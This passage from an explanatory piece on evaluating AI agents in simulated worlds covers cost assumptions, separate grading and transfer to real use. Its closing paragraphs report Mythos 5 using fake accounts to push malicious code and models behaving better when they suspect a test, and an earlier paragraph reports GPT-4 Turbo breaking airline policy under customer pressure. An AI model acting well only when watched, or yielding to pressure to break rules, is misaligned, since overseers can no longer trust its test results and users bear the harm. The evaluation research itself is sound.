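The experimenters decide how much a breakdown costs, whereas the fault rate is a fact about the simulated world. Suppose an agent thinks a breakdown could injure someone and sets its cost at $1,000 instead of $100. It stops the machine even after a silence, because with a 10% chance of a fault, running would cost about $97 by its own values. The evaluator records a choice loss of $30.3, although the agent's belief is accurate and its choice follows from its values. An evaluator who saw only the choice could also blame the agent's beliefs, since unusual beliefs and unusual values can lead to the same choices.

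Stating the costs in the prompt makes the grade clearer, but the choice loss then measures only how well the agent pursues an objective that someone else has set. Real users often ask an agent to fill in the costs itself, and the choice loss does not show what the agent would pursue in that case.

Experimenters can also check how far their conclusions depend on the costs they assume. In the factory, stopping the machine only after an alarm costs $15.20 a morning plus 6% of the cost of a breakdown. Always stopping costs $40, and always running costs 30% of the cost of a breakdown. Following the alarm is the best of the three policies whenever a breakdown costs between about $63 and $413. Someone who thinks a breakdown costs $300, rather than the experimenters' $100, can still agree that following the alarm is best.

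Agents with equal scores can still differ on a second objective. On the corrected airline tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo performed about equally well. But Kirgis and colleagues found that when the simulated customer pushed for an exception, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini to break the policy by granting it. Both models are old, but newer ones with similar scores could differ in the same way.

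Baek and colleagues likewise score task success and safe handling of data separately. They do not credit an agent with keeping secrets out of an email it never sent, because doing so would make an agent that gave up early look safe. They also count how often such criteria do not apply.

### What carries over to real use

An agent that scores perfectly in one simulated factory may just have a habit that suits that factory. For example, it might always stop the machine after an alarm, which is right when 30% of machines are faulty. In a real factory where only 2% are faulty, the chance of a fault after an alarm is about 0.08, so keeping the machine running costs $7.50 on average and the habit wastes $32.50 per alarm. Experimenters can detect such habits by changing the fault rate between simulated worlds. An agent that adjusts correctly each time is more likely to do well in a real factory,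 if it can find out the real fault rate.

The Singapore and Korea institutes agreed on common scenarios but built their test environments independently, so a failure that appears in both environments is less likely to come from a mistake in one of them.

Separate grades for different situations carry over to real use better than an overall average. Suppose an agent wrongly grants refunds to 2% of ordinary customers and 30% of persistent ones. If 10% of simulated customers are persistent, its overall error rate is 4.8%. If half of a company's real customers are persistent, the expected rate is 16%. The company can calculate this only if the evaluator reports the two rates separately, and it still has to assume that real customers persuade the agent about as well as simulated ones.

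Bad behaviour in a test is usually stronger evidence than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the agent believes it is in a simulation, partly because Mythos 5 mistook real people for simulated ones. Good behaviour is weak evidence when an agent suspects a test, because an agent that only wants to avoid being caught would also behave well.

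Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better than earlier Anthropic models in the recreated incident, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it was more aware of being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models improved because of training or this awareness. An improvement caused by training should also appear in real use, but one caused by awareness may disappear whenever a model thinks its situation is real.
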